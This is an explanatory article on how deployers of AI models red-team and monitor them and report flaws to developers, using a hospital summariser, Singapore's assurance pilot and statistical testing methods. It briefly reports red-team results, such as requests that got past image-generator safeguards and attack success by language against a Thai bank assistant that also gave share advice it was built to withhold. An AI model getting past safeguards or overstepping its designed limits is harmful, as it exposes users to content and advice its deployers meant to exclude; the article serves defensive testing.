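# Red-teaming and continuous testing by organisations that deploy AI, as safety feedback to developers

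## What is safety feedback from a deployer?

Safety feedback from a deployer is information that an organisation using an AI model gives the model's developer about how the model fails in use, with enough evidence for the developer to correct the fault. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train general-purpose language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and write text in response to instructions. Hospitals, banks, public agencies and software firms buy access to these models and build them into their own services. These deployers see how a model performs with real patients and invoices, but they usually cannot change the model themselves.

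Deployers turn what they see into evidence through red-teaming and continuous testing. Red-teaming is a deliberate, authorised attempt to make a system fail or cause harm, in order to find its faults. Continuous testing is repeated measurement of a system in use, on a schedule and after every change. Testers use both to look for flaws, which are reproducible behaviours that create a safety, security or fairness risk, whether or not they have caused harm. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people report flaws, defines the term more broadly, as any conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. Under either definition, whether a behaviour counts as a flaw depends a good deal on the setting. A summary that drops a sentence is a nuisance in a sales office, but it could be a safety risk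 in a clinic if the sentence mentions a patient's chest pain.

### The parties, and a hospital

Suppose a hospital group receives some 3,000 messages a day from patients through an online portal. Its software team has built an assistant that summarises each message in two or three sentences and proposes a label: urgent, soon or routine. A nurse reads the summary first and opens the full message if the summary gives a reason to. The assistant uses a language model that the group did not train, and the group buys access to it through a cloud company. After some weeks, the team notices that when a message opens with an administrative request and mentions a symptom further down, the summary sometimes includes the request but omits the symptom. For example, a patient asks for a repeat prescription and adds four paragraphs later that the chest pain has come back, but the nurse sees a prescription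 request marked "routine".

The company that trained the model is its developer. It can change the model's built-in safeguards and its weights, the numbers set during training that determine what the model writes. The cloud company is a distributor because it sells access to another company's model. The hospital group is the deployer because it uses the model in its own work but did not train it. The nurses are the end users. Patients never use the assistant, but they bear the harm when it errs. A university group or government institute that tests the same model, without selling it or using it in its own work, is an outside evaluator.

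Developers and deployers are not always this distinct. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of the leading AI companies, counts a company as a developer if it trains a leading model from scratch or significantly extends an existing model's capabilities, for instance by training it further. A hospital group that did this to a bought model would count as a developer and would have some faults of its own to correct. There can also be several deployers, in sequence or in parallel, as *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes. If the hospital group had instead bought a finished assistant from a software firm, both would be deployers, and a nurse's complaint would have to pass through one more organisation to reach the developer. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) lists six roles, with separate ones for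 those who supply data and infrastructure.

A company's role depends on what it does with a particular model, so one company can hold several roles. Google is a developer because it trains the Gemini models. It is also a distributor because it sells access to other companies' models through its cloud service, Vertex AI. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) compares nine companies that serve their own models with seven hosting services, and includes Google in both groups. If a Google team built a product on one of those other companies' models, Google would be a deployer too. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) states more generally that one entity may take on several roles and that several entities may contribute to a single role. The EU's AI Act uses a further term, "provider", for whoever places a system or model on the market, whether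 or not they trained it, and some reporting duties depend on who counts as the provider.

Feedback is worth the trouble because developers, deployers and users know different things. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, developers know their models' limitations and known ways of failing but not how customers will use them. Deployers, often smaller and less technically capable, adapt the models for the settings where harm occurs. Users know best what they will do with the output but may not know about faults that developers or deployers have already found. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) points out that there may be nobody with a view of the whole system, because each party controls different components.

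### Where a fault can sit

A nurse uses an AI system rather than a model alone. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as one or more models together with data inputs, hardware, software and interfaces. Abraham and Bucknall sort the changes that companies make to such a system after release into three layers, which can also be used to locate a fault.

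The model itself, meaning its weights, is at the bottom. The weights change when the developer trains the model further or distils it (trains a smaller model to imitate it), or when somebody quantizes it (stores the weights at lower numerical precision so that it costs less to run). The hospital's lost symptom would be a problem at this level if the model generally favoured the opening lines of a text, whatever its instructions.

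Around the model sits everything else that shapes an answer:

- the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that accompanies every request;
- safety classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests or outputs and block those they judge harmful;
- retrieval, which fetches documents for the model to read;
- tools, other programs that the model can call;
- routing, the choice of which model answers a given request.

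Perhaps the hospital itself asks for "the patient's main request" in its prompt, which makes the omission likely. Or perhaps a classifier blocks a message that mentions self-harm, so the summary comes back empty.

The outermost layer is the interface. For example, the portal might cut off a complete summary after 200 characters. Abraham and Bucknall include in this layer the differences between a company's chatbot and its API, through which other companies' software uses the model. They found seven companies that offer both, and none disclosed which dated version its chatbot was running. A nurse who reproduces the fault in the developer's public chatbot has therefore shown little about the hospital's assistant.

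The layers do not correspond one-to-one with the parties. The hospital writes its own prompt and chooses what to retrieve, but the developer may run classifiers and routing, and the distributor may add more. Abraham and Bucknall record that Microsoft's Azure filters content by default in a way that OpenAI's own API does not, so the same GPT-5 model behaves differently depending on where a customer buys it. A host's choices can also affect the weights, including the precision at which it runs them. Together AI publishes the precision it uses for gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has released, but Groq, another host, does not. A deployer that complains to the developer about a model may therefore be describing the effects of a filter that the developer has never seen. Any of these companies may also change its part without telling anyone, which Abraham and Bucknall call a silent update.

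### Measurements, examples, records and accounts

People use "evaluation", "red-teaming", "monitoring" and "incident reporting" loosely, and the activities overlap. Brundage and colleagues define evaluation as any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of AI systems and the organisations that run them, which covers most of the other activities too. It is more practical to distinguish them by what each one produces for the tester.

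An evaluation, in the narrower sense, produces a measurement. The hospital team writes 500 test messages, each containing an urgent symptom, and counts how many of the summaries keep the symptom. If 470 do, the score is 94%, which the team can compare with next month's score or another model's.

Red-teaming produces examples of failures. Ahmad and colleagues report that OpenAI commonly has its red-teamers record the prompt and its output, the category of the problem, a risk level and the reasons for choosing that level. If a red-teamer sets out to find bad summaries and collects twenty, they prove that the failure exists but don't show how often it happens in ordinary traffic, because the red-teamer picked the cases.

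Monitoring gives the hospital a record of what the assistant does over time, and an alert when the recorded figures change. If the share of messages that the assistant labels urgent falls from 6% to 4% in a single day, the hospital doesn't yet know whether anything went wrong, but someone should investigate.

An incident report gives an account of one event, an incident being an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. The near misses matter. If the nurse happens to open the full message, reads about the chest pain and sends the patient to the emergency department, nobody has come to harm and the hospital has still learned something. (The definition in *FLARE-AI* is stricter and requires actual harm, loss or a policy violation.)

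The findings from one activity are often used in another. Ahmad and colleagues explain that OpenAI uses red-teamers' findings to build automated evaluations that it can rerun on later models. The hospital could build a similar evaluation from its near miss.

### Who does the testing

In the *FLARE-AI* study, Longpre and colleagues group testers by their independence from the developer. First-party testers are the developer's own staff, second-party testers work under contract to it, and third-party testers are independent. In the talk *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, Longpre placed the UK government's AI Security Institute and OpenAI's network of outside red-teamers in the second group, and users, journalists and researchers in the third.

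A developer's own staff have the deepest access and know the model best, but they work for a company that wants to release it. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. Developers have also made documented changes after testing by outsiders they invited. Outside red-teamers working with OpenAI found a class of requests that got past the defences against sexual images in its DALL-E image generators, and OpenAI strengthened those defences before it deployed the system. Brundage and colleagues also report that tests by the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety issues that developers dealt with before release. These cases show that developers can act on what others find, but they involve hired or invited experts and governments, so they are not evidence about deployers.

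Independent outsiders are numerous, work quickly, and cover a wider range of languages and professions than any company employs. But developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) identifies this as one of the main limits on outside scrutiny.

Deployers fit this scheme badly. The developer has not hired the hospital to test anything; the hospital is the developer's customer. In auditing more generally, "second party" refers to an organisation auditing its own suppliers. ISO (2025), the international standards body, uses the term this way in the draft that preceded its *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026). By that usage, a hospital is a second-party tester when it examines a model it has bought in, and a first-party tester when it examines its own prompt and portal. It is hardly a third party in either case,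 because it depends on the developer for a service that might be expensive to replace, has signed the supplier's terms, and has reasons not to advertise that its patient messaging goes wrong. But it has no motive to make the model look good. It may even be tempted to blame the model for a badly written prompt, and a developer would be right to check for that.

### From a test to a safer model

Feedback improves a model only at the end of a sequence, which has six steps.

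1. Test. Hospital staff put messages through the assistant, on a schedule or in a red-teaming exercise, and a summary loses a symptom.
2. Confirm. They repeat the test, because a language model's output can vary from one run to the next. Then they remove their own prompt and retrieval to see whether the fault survives. If it disappears, the fault was theirs and they can mend it without troubling anyone.
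3. Report. They send the developer, directly or through the distributor, the evidence it needs to see the fault for itself, using invented messages in place of patients' real ones.
4. Triage. The developer's staff try to reproduce the fault, judge how serious it is and decide who should deal with it, if anyone.
5. Change. The developer trains the model further or adjusts a safeguard.
6. Retest. Both sides run the original tests again. A fixed test that a team reruns after a change, to see whether behaviour has become worse, is a regression test. The hospital also does well to keep some held-out tests, cases that it never sent, since a model that passes only the reported cases may simply have learned those.

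The hospital can carry out the first three steps by itself, but it has no power over the fourth and fifth. If the loop stops after the report, the model's weights and built-in safeguards stay the same. The hospital can still protect its own patients by rewriting its prompt, telling nurses to open every message, or switching the assistant off. But an insurer or another clinic that summarises letters with the same model still has the flaw and hasn't been told about it. Brundage and colleagues call improvements "upstream" in the supply chain highly leveraged, because they reach the many applications that others have built on top. That wider benefit is lost if the developer doesn't read the report.

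A report that gets no answer still has some value. The hospital might publish its findings or show them to a regulator, and other deployers could then take precautions. But each deployer would have to work around the fault separately, and only the developer could remove it for all of them.

Even if one developer acts on a deployer's report, other developers' systems may have the same flaw. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) points to flaws that carry over from one company's systems to another's, and the *FLARE-AI* study found little evidence that developers share the reports they receive with competitors. Whoever finds such a flaw has to tell every affected company separately. In a talk based on the 2025 paper, Longpre said that people who find a flaw tend to keep it to themselves, email a single company or post it on social media. He was speaking of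 users, journalists and researchers, whereas a hospital group with a contract at least knows which company supplies its system.

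## What can a deployer find that a developer misses?

A deployer can find failures that nobody would recognise without facts the developer doesn't have. "Patient requests a repeat prescription" is a fluent and true summary of the message in the hospital example. To see that it is dangerous, someone has to open the original message, and to see how dangerous, someone has to know that the patient arrived in the emergency department two days later. The hospital group holds the message, the summary and the outcome. (A comparison with patients' later diagnoses is how a Michigan hospital learned that a sepsis-warning model from Epic, a maker of medical-records software, missed many cases.)

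The hospital also knows its staff's abbreviations, its patients' languages and the records and tools that the assistant can reach. In an interview study of 17 red-teamers, practitioners reported that some risks to vulnerable users stay invisible until deployment, though the study doesn't estimate how often this happens. The claim is plausible because a tester who invents a patient's message tends to put the symptom where a reader would expect it, while a frightened patient writing in a second language may put it last, after apologising.

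The developer has advantages that a deployer almost entirely lacks. It can compare complaints from many customers, which can make it obvious that thirty clinics have each dismissed the same fault as a local nuisance. It can also run the same message through earlier versions of the model, examine the training data and inspect the model's internal workings.

### What the developer is allowed to see

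How much of a deployer's usage a developer can examine depends on the contract between them. Under their standard business terms in 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not train models on business customers' prompts and outputs unless the customer agreed. OpenAI and Anthropic normally deleted API prompts and outputs within 30 days, with exceptions for suspected abuse and legal demands, and some customers could arrange for them to keep almost nothing. Google's Vertex AI cached prompts and outputs for up to 24 hours by default and could log prompts that looked abusive. Companies often revise these terms, so a deployer needs to check the version in its own contract.

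When a deployer buys access to a model through a distributor, the developer may be unable to see how the model is used. Amazon's cloud service Bedrock, for example, sells access to Anthropic's Claude and other models. According to Amazon's documentation in 2025, the models' developers had no access to customers' prompts or outputs, and Bedrock did not store them by default.

These protections for patients are sensible, but they limit what the developer can learn about failures. If the hospital buys its model on terms like Bedrock's, the developer never sees the exchange in which the symptom was lost. If it buys directly, the developer may keep the exchange for some weeks, but mainly to catch abuse, and a short, polite summary of a prescription request would not trigger an abuse filter. If the hospital connects a patient's heart attack to a bad summary on day 40, the developer may have deleted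 its copy on day 30. Unless the hospital has opted in to sharing its data, or another customer or the developer's own testers happen to find the same fault, the developer will learn of the failure only from the hospital's report.

### Singapore's pilot

The largest published attempt to test deployers' systems in a common format is Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, launched in February 2025 by the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation. The pilot paired 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms (AI Verify Foundation, *Assurance Pilot Main Report*, 2025). The tester could not be the organisation that built or deployed the application, and had to test the whole application rather than only the model inside it. The findings therefore come from outside testers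 working with deployers, and are weaker evidence of what deployers would find alone.

Of the 17 applications, nine were in full production, seven were in beta or open to selected users, and one was still in testing. Twelve served an organisation's own staff and five served the public. The applications included a hospital's report summariser, an airport's chatbot, an anti-money-laundering assistant and a tool for screening job candidates. Fifteen used a language model to summarise, and 13 used retrieval.

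Each deployer first named the risks it cared about most. Deployers named inaccuracy most often, followed by breaches of their industry's rules and harmful content. Testers rarely used off-the-shelf benchmarks except for harmful content, because no public benchmark contains the right answers to questions about one company's internal documents. They wrote or generated test cases for each application, and some added red-teaming or simulations of unusual users. Thirteen of the 17 pairs had trouble finding suitable test data. Most ran only a few hundred cases, though two testers ran tens or hundreds of thousands.

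The case closest to the hospital example is an application at Changi General Hospital that read colonoscopy and tissue reports, extracted eight facts such as the number and size of polyps, and recommended when the patient should have the next examination. It used a fine-tuned version of Claude, which the hospital accessed through a Singapore government platform. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025), the testing firm SoftServe checked the extracted facts and the recommendations separately against those the hospital's experts had supplied for about 100 anonymised reports. In some cases the recommendation was right although an extracted fact was wrong, because several criteria can lead to the same recommendation. Testing only the recommendations would have missed these errors, and the same error might lead to a wrong recommendation for another patient.

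The hospital's experts also knew that some facts matter more than others, which a general-purpose score would not have reflected. A standard measure of summary quality may give every fact in the source equal weight. The AI Verify Foundation points out that a wrong number of polyps can make an otherwise complete summary of a colonoscopy report worthless.

Local knowledge mattered in other pairs too. Fourtitude, which builds customer-service chatbots for public agencies and utilities in Malaysia, gave its tester a curated set of examples touching on the country's religious and racial sensitivities. The AI Verify Foundation's *Fourtitude.ai x AIDX* (2025) describes ambiguous cases where the acceptable answer depended on local norms and legal precedent. Testers of a staff assistant at HTX, a Singapore government science agency, struggled to separate useful inference from invention, according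 to the AI Verify Foundation's *HTX x Knovel* (2025). Making that distinction requires someone who knows the work. The AI Verify Foundation's *Ultra mAinds x AIQURIS x AIDX* (2025) reports that some translations failed intermittently without a clear pattern, so the testers wanted to monitor each software component separately.

The pilot provides little evidence about how often deployed systems fail. IMDA and the foundation did not seek access to the test results, so the published material consists of methods and lessons, with hardly any failure rates. The main report also does not describe any route for findings to reach the companies that had trained the models. A deployer may have told its supplier privately, but the pilot did not require it to.

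### The sandbox that followed

The pilot became a standing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, on 7 July 2025. Each engagement lasts up to three months and ends in a published case study or report, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). The AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) reports that the programme had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors by May 2026. That total appears to include the pilot, since the foundation's *Case Study Compendium* (2026) lists 17 cases from 2025 and 13 from 2026.

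Jingjai is the most informative of the new cases for a model developer. It is an assistant that answers questions about insurance and benefits for staff at KBTG, the technology arm of Thailand's Kasikornbank. Employees write to it in Thai, in English, in a mixture of the two, and in Thai spelled with Roman letters. The testing firm Vulcan combined 11 threats, 29 attack techniques and those four formats into 1,276 test cases, 319 per format. The AI Verify Foundation's *Jingjai* reports that attacks in Thai succeeded slightly more often than attacks in English, though the foundation acknowledges that the sample was limited. Attacks in Romanised Thai succeeded less often, but Vulcan examined the answers and concluded that the assistant had not properly understood the questions. A developer comparing only success rates by language might have recorded the lower rate as strong protection.

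Vulcan also found that the assistant handled well-known political controversies well but showed bias against people from rural Thailand compared with people from Bangkok. In one Thai-language conversation, it named specific shares to buy, although KBTG had built it to give facts but not advice.

KBTG supplied no data for these tests and did not review the test cases, so it mainly helped by establishing how its employees write. That was enough to extend the testing beyond English and standard Thai. Language also mattered in IMDA's own red-teaming challenge of January 2026, where applications were far more secure in English than in Southeast Asian languages, according to GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026). IMDA officials suggested that a shortage of regional training data might be one cause. If they are right, much of the remedy would have to come from developers.

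The AI Verify Foundation's sandbox has no formal way of telling model developers about weaknesses found in testing. *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) states that the sandbox is for applications, not the underlying models, and that results remain confidential to the tester and the organisation whose application is tested, unless they agree to share them. Confidentiality probably makes companies more willing to take part, but it also means that a developer learns of a weakness in its model only if the deployer passes it on or the published case study gives enough detail.

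A separate Singapore exercise did include a developer. Google and three government agencies tested AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with some autonomy, and published the results on 20 May 2026. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *AI Agents Sandbox* (2026), a law firm's summary, one aim was for the findings to inform how agents are developed. That aim is not evidence that any model was changed as a result.

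### Where a deployer is badly placed

Deployers are poor judges of the most serious risks. Testing whether a model would give real help to someone making a biological weapon requires specialists who can tell a workable answer from one that only sounds plausible, and they may need clearance to discuss the details. A hospital group's software team has neither the expertise nor the clearance, and its contract may forbid the test. Ordinary use of the hospital's patient portal won't show whether the model would give such help either. This work falls to developers, government institutes and specialists under contract.

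A small test will probably miss a rare fault. If a fault occurs with probability *p* in each independent test, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* tests is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a fault that occurs once in 10,000 messages, the hospital would have about a 5% chance of seeing it in its 500 test messages. To reach 95%, the team would need roughly 30,000 messages. The portal receives that many in ten days, but comparing each one with its summary would take 500 hours at a minute per message. Even a fault that affected one report in 100 would have had a more than one-in-three chance of not appearing in Changi's 100 reports.

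A rare fault will appear more often across a developer's many customers than at one hospital. A fault that occurs once in a million messages would appear about once a year at this hospital, but about three times a day across a thousand hospitals of the same size. The developer can learn from these failures only if it can see them or the hospitals report them, which again raises the problem of the contract terms.

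Deployers may also blame the model for a fault of their own. City Developments, a Singapore property company, had an internal chatbot that answered managers' questions about its buildings. When the testing firm Knovel Engineering asked for the same figure in different words, it received different answers. The AI Verify Foundation's *CityInsights* gives the example of an average remaining lease of 0.02 years in one answer and 0.0177 in another. That difference might be just rounding, although the testers thought otherwise. But the chatbot also answered "unknown" where the company's database held a definite value, which rounding cannot explain. The database was correct, and the testers traced the fault to retrieval. If the company had told the model's developer that the model invented figures, the developer would have looked in the wrong place.

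### Finding the faulty component

The remedy is to change one component at a time, keep everything else fixed and rerun the same tests. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* recommends a similar approach, starting with the application's outputs and then moving to its components. Suppose the hospital team runs these tests with its 500 invented messages, each with an urgent symptom, and gets the following hypothetical results.

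| Set-up | Summaries that lose the symptom, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Complete assistant, first run | 30 |
| Complete assistant, second run | 33 |
| Summary captured before the portal displays it | 31 |
| Retrieval switched off | 29 |
| Same model bought from a different host | 31 |
| Plain prompt: "Summarise this message and include every symptom" | 12 |
| Plain prompt with another developer's model | 2 |

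The two runs of the complete assistant come first because they show how much the count varies when nothing has changed. Given that variation, the next three results give no reason to suspect the portal, the retrieved documents or the first host's filters. Every other test uses the hospital's own prompt, and replacing it with the plain prompt removes more than half of the losses, so the hospital should rewrite its prompt before it complains to anyone.

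Twelve losses remain even when the instruction is about as clear as it could be. The last row changes only the model, and the replacement, from another developer, loses two. So the task is feasible, and most of the twelve losses probably come from the original model or something its developer has added around it. Those twelve cases are worth sending to the developer. If the hospital complained about all thirty, the developer could fairly reply that the model had done what the hospital asked, which was to give "the patient's main request".

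A team that varies one thing at a time may miss faults that need two conditions at once. Knovel found that the property chatbot's access controls failed only when two circumstances coincided. The test may also be wrong. At Changi, SoftServe used code based on the medical guideline to check the recommendations, and the AI Verify Foundation reports that the code omitted some unusual cases. Someone with clinical knowledge should therefore read a sample of the failures before the team blames any component.

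The hospital can change hosts and models, but it usually cannot switch off the developer's safety classifiers or see which model a router chose for a particular request. Once it has shown that the fault persists through every change it can make, only the developer can establish whether the model's weights are the cause.

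## How can a deployer keep testing a system that changes?

The comparisons traced more than half of the hospital's lost symptoms to its own prompt, but they describe the assistant as it was on one day. Afterwards the team rewrites the prompt, someone adds documents for the assistant to retrieve, the cloud host adjusts a filter and the developer releases a new version of the model. Any of these can bring back an old fault or create a new one. The hospital therefore needs a fixed set of tests it can rerun, and some idea of how large a difference between two runs to take seriously.

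### The test set and its pass criteria

The best test cases come from failures that have already happened. The team starts with the message in which chest pain followed a prescription request, rewritten with an invented patient. It then writes variants with the symptom in the last line, in a second language, or misspelt. Nurses' corrections and patients' complaints supply more cases. Past failures alone don't represent ordinary traffic, so the team adds messages that resemble it in length, language and subject. Many of these contain nothing urgent, so that an assistant that labels everything urgent can't get full marks.

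Each case needs a written pass criterion before anyone runs it. A nurse and a program can both apply the criterion "the summary mentions every symptom in the message". If the criterion were "the summary is good", two reviewers could disagree, and a team in a hurry could decide afterwards that a bad result was acceptable. The whole set needs a criterion too. The hospital might require that no summary omits a sign of a heart attack or stroke, and that no more than 2% omit any other urgent symptom. Because a language model's output varies, the criterion must also specify how many times to run each message and how many of those runs may fail.

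Adding new cases can change the score even when the assistant hasn't changed. The simplest approach is to keep the old set unchanged, continue reporting its score, and put the new cases in a second set. The hospital also keeps some cases as held-out tests.

### Fixing the version

Next, the hospital keeps constant whatever it can, starting with the model. Developers commonly sell a model under both a dated name, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, which refers to one snapshot, and an alias, such as gpt-5, which refers to whichever snapshot the developer currently serves. Abraham and Bucknall found that all nine developers in their sample offered names with a version or date, but only five documented that customers could pin a snapshot, and only two published a list of which snapshot each alias stood for. The alias deepseek-chat went through ten documented releases in nineteen months. A company that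 built a product on it would have changed models repeatedly without editing its own code.

A pinned snapshot doesn't last for ever, because developers retire old models. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, though Amazon's Bedrock listed it until 10 September. The hospital should look up the model's retirement date on its own host and test the successor well before then.

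Pinning a model also doesn't prevent changes to the systems that run it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a routing error that sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. The error affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers raised this to 16% in the worst hour. The share peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI, although all these customers had requested the same model. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the degradation that users were reporting, and its privacy controls limited which conversations its engineers could examine, so it relied partly on users' reports to isolate the bugs.

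For this reason the hospital records the host, the model name, the prompt, the settings and the state of the retrieved documents with every test run. If results worsen on one host but not on another, the team can start looking for the cause by comparing these records.

### How many messages are enough?

The team reruns the whole set after every change it makes or hears of. Suppose it rewrites the prompt and runs 300 messages, each with an urgent symptom, and every summary keeps the symptom. The true failure rate could still be above zero, because a system with a 0.99% failure rate would pass all 300 one time in twenty. The team can therefore put a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate. (After *n* trials without a failure, the bound is roughly 3/*n*.) If 180 of the day's 3,000 messages describe something urgent, a 1% failure rate would still mean almost two lost symptoms a day.

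The 300 trials have to be independent. If the team ran thirty messages ten times each, it would learn a lot about those messages but much less about the other ways patients write.

It takes more messages to detect a deterioration. Suppose that the old version loses the symptom in 2% of cases and the new one in 4%. The hospital wants an 80% chance of noticing (the power of the test) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (the significance level). If each version gets its own messages, the number needed per version is approximately

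*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. With *p*₁ = 0.02 and *p*₂ = 0.04, this gives about 1,140 messages per version. With only 500 per version, the hospital would have a 46% chance of noticing that its failure rate had doubled.

It can often use fewer messages by running the same ones through both versions. Some messages are harder than others, so if each version gets different messages, a difference in their failure rates may partly reflect the messages. The usual method, McNemar's test, uses only the messages that one version passes and the other fails, because the rest don't help show which version is worse. It checks whether those failures are split evenly between the versions. How many fewer messages the deployer needs depends on how often both versions fail on the same ones, as these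 calculations for the same rise from 2% to 4% show.

| Comparison | Messages needed |
|---|---|
| Different messages for each version | 1,140 per version |
| Same messages, but the two versions' failures are unrelated | about 1,140 |
| Same messages; the new version loses 3% that the old one got right and mends 1% | about 780 |
| Same messages; the new version loses 2% that the old one got right and mends none | about 390 |

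Two versions of the same assistant will probably share many failures, so the lower rows are more realistic than the second. But the team can't know the overlap until it has run both versions, and 390 is the best case.

Looking at many results at once makes false alarms more likely. If the hospital splits its results by five languages and four kinds of symptom, it has 20 comparisons. When nothing has changed and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Even a single comparison, repeated every week for a year, will produce two or three false alarms on average. The team could divide the significance level by the number of comparisons and use 0.25% for each of the 20, but then it would miss more real deteriorations. It is more practical to name one main measure in advance and treat an odd result anywhere else as a reason to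 write fresh messages of that kind and test again. If Portuguese messages about breathlessness look worse on both the original set and the fresh one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

### Machine graders and their mistakes

At a minute per message, marking 1,140 messages for two versions would take a nurse 38 hours. Many teams give the marking to a second language model, a grader, which reads each output and marks it pass or fail. (Researchers usually call this "LLM-as-a-judge".)

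The grader's own errors distort the result. Its sensitivity is the share of bad summaries that it fails, and its specificity is the share of good summaries that it passes. Say the sensitivity is 90%, the specificity is 97%, and the grader fails 6% of the hospital's summaries. Some of those are good summaries that it failed by mistake. If *θ* is the true failure rate, then

observed rate = *θ* × sensitivity + (1 − *θ*) × (1 − specificity)

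and, solving for *θ*,

*θ* = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.06 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.87 ≈ 3.4%.

Out of 1,000 summaries, about 34 are bad. The grader fails 31 of those but also fails 29 good ones, so nearly half of its fail verdicts are wrong.

Epidemiologists have long used this correction for imperfect medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to graders and adds a confidence interval. The interval allows for chance in both the test set and the hand-labelled examples used to measure the grader's accuracy. It can be very wide when failures are rare. If clinicians had measured the hospital's grader on 200 good and 100 bad summaries, and the grader had then marked 1,140, the interval around the corrected rate of 3.4% would run from zero to roughly 6%. Most of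 the uncertainty comes from the specificity. The observed 6% would correspond to a true rate of 1.2% if the specificity were really 95%, and 5.6% if it were 99%. Clinicians would have to check about 1,100 good summaries to know the specificity to within one percentage point.

Nurses can save time by reading only the summaries that the grader failed, 60 in every thousand, which takes an hour. If they confirm 31 of the 60, the team divides 3.1% by the sensitivity of 90% and gets 3.4% again, without relying on the specificity. The team still needs a decent estimate of the sensitivity, but an error of a few points barely changes the result at these rates.

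Comparing two models is riskier than scoring one, because a grader can be more accurate on one model's writing than on another's. Suppose the hospital measures its grader once and uses the same correction for every version. The new version writes longer summaries, the true failure rate stays at 3.4%, and the grader's specificity on the longer text is only 95%. The grader fails 7.9% of the summaries. The hospital's correction, which still assumes a specificity of 97%, gives an estimated failure rate of 5.7%, so the hospital rejects a version that is no worse than the last.

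*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this happens with real models. It measures a grader's quality by the correction's denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which ranges from 0 for a useless grader to 1 for a perfect one (the hospital's grader scores 0.87). On a set of biology questions, one grader scored 0.38 on answers from one model and only 0.09 on answers from another. In the worst case, a correction shared between two models indicated with high confidence that the worse model was better. The error grows as the denominator shrinks, so any mismatch has a larger effect when the grader is poor. Fiedler recommends measuring the grader separately for each model first, which requires some of the labelling that a shared correction was supposed to avoid.

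Even a good grader often can't see a fault, because nobody has shown it the original message. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, gave three graders the same outputs with and without the source material. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items caught and the share of sound items left alone, where 0.5 is chance. On one benchmark, the graders scored between 0.57 and 0.59 without the source and between 0.78 and 0.80 with it. Access to the source made more difference than the choice of grader, even though the graders' prices differed by a factor of 10 or more. A hospital should therefore make sure that its grader gets the patient's message before paying for a better grader.

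Giving the grader a reference summary written by a nurse may not work as well. On news summaries, showing a grader the source article made it more precise, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain, probably because an article can have many acceptable summaries. Acting on a badly informed grader's complaints can also do harm. In one experiment, a system revised its answers in response to complaints from a grader that hadn't seen the instructions, and the share of the instructions' requirements that it met fell from 84% to 70%. Simply telling the system to revise raised the share to 87%. A team that tunes its prompt by feeding the grader's complaints back in could have the same problem.

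Kumar and colleagues found that about a tenth of the source, the part closest to the claims being checked, accounted for almost all of the effect of showing the source. This finding would mislead the hospital if applied unchanged, because the faults in their main tests were passages of the output that human annotators had marked as wrong, and an omitted symptom leaves no passage to mark. If the team trimmed each message to the lines most similar to its summary, it would remove the chest pain that the summary had left out. The study is also a preprint from a single company, Hosho. Most of its numerical predictions from theory failed, but the measured effect of showing the source is much better supported than the theory.

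### Watching for changes nobody announced

The hospital can't test after a change it doesn't know about, so it also runs a small fixed set on a schedule, say 50 messages every night, while keeping its own side constant. These tests can show that the outputs have changed. If the labels have been steady for a month and eight of them flip overnight, the system has probably changed, whether or not the new labels are worse. Fifty messages are far too few, though, to detect a rise in failures from 2% to 4%, which would mean two failures instead of one.

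Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, tested a way to detect model changes with very short requests. Every hour, they sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints, the addresses at which ten companies served models. They asked for one token (a word or part of one) in reply, and the probabilities the model gave to the likeliest tokens. These probabilities vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so the method averages them over 24 hours and compares adjacent days. It flagged a change only if the difference was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's recent average. In a little over four months, it flagged 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year.

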